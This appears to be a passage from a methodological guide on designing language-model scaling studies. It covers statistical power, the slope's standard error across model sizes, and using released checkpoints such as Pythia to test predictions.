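Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant effect when an effect of a given size exists. With the interval in the example, the study had only 17 per cent power to detect a true slope of 0.05, which would raise the outcome by about a quarter over a hundredfold increase in size. For 80 per cent power, the true slope would have to be about 0.14, which nearly doubles the outcome over the same increase. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing the equivalence test when size has no effect, the study would need an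 interval about a third as wide.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* is unusual in reporting how large an effect its null result could have missed. It tested for any advantage that circuits had on the kind of token used to find them, and had 80 per cent power only for advantages of at least 0.013 to 0.026 accuracy points, depending on the model. As a positive control, it applied the method to a set of small transformers that used different components for two rules, and the method detected the difference.

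### Why the range of sizes matters more than the number of models

The standard error of the slope, which determines the width of the confidence interval, is

s / √Σ(x − x̄)²,

where x is the base-10 logarithm of each model's parameter count, x̄ is the average of these logarithms, and s is the typical scatter of the results around the line. Models near the average size add almost nothing to the sum, while those at the extremes add a great deal. The table assumes s = 0.1, which means that results typically differ from the trend by about a quarter.

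| Design | Number of models | Largest ÷ smallest | Standard error of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced sizes | 10 | 10 | 0.099 |
| Evenly spaced sizes | 106 | 10 | 0.033 |
| Two models at each extreme | 4 | 1,000 | 0.033 |

Four models spread over a thousandfold range determine the slope as precisely as 106 models spread over a tenfold range. But four models are too few to estimate the scatter reliably, and with only two sizes it is impossible to tell whether the trend bends. A more practical design would use three or more widely separated sizes, with several random seeds at each. Lourie and colleagues also recommend a few well-separated sizes rather than many close together.

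Lourie, Hu and Cho found an example of too narrow a range. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend across 200 checkpoints (saved versions of models) with 20 million to 1 billion parameters. The checkpoints covered only a narrow range of loss, and a trend was clearer in another study's models, which covered a wider range.

### What released models can settle

If a developer has released a model's weights, researchers can measure intermediate quantities and run ablations without training anything. Trott analysed 16 checkpoints from each of nine random seeds at four model sizes, 576 in all, on a 2022 laptop. Analysing larger models takes more hardware, but far less than training them. Researchers need new training runs to change the training data, the optimizer or the architecture, or to tune each size separately.

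Released models can partly replace a factorial experiment. The Pythia models all trained on the same text, and their developers saved many checkpoints, so the checkpoints form a grid of model sizes and token counts. But a checkpoint saved after 20 billion tokens of a 300-billion-token run isn't equivalent to a model whose training ended at 20 billion, because its learning rate hasn't fallen to its final value. The grid also can't separate the effect of token count from the effect of the number of updates, because the batch size never varied.

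Testing a prediction made in advance doesn't always require a new training run. A researcher could measure a mechanism in Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters, publish a prediction for the existing 12-billion-parameter model, and only then examine the larger model. This would test the claim as long as nobody had already measured that quantity in the larger model. Testing the claim for an untried training method would still require someone to train the larger model with that method.
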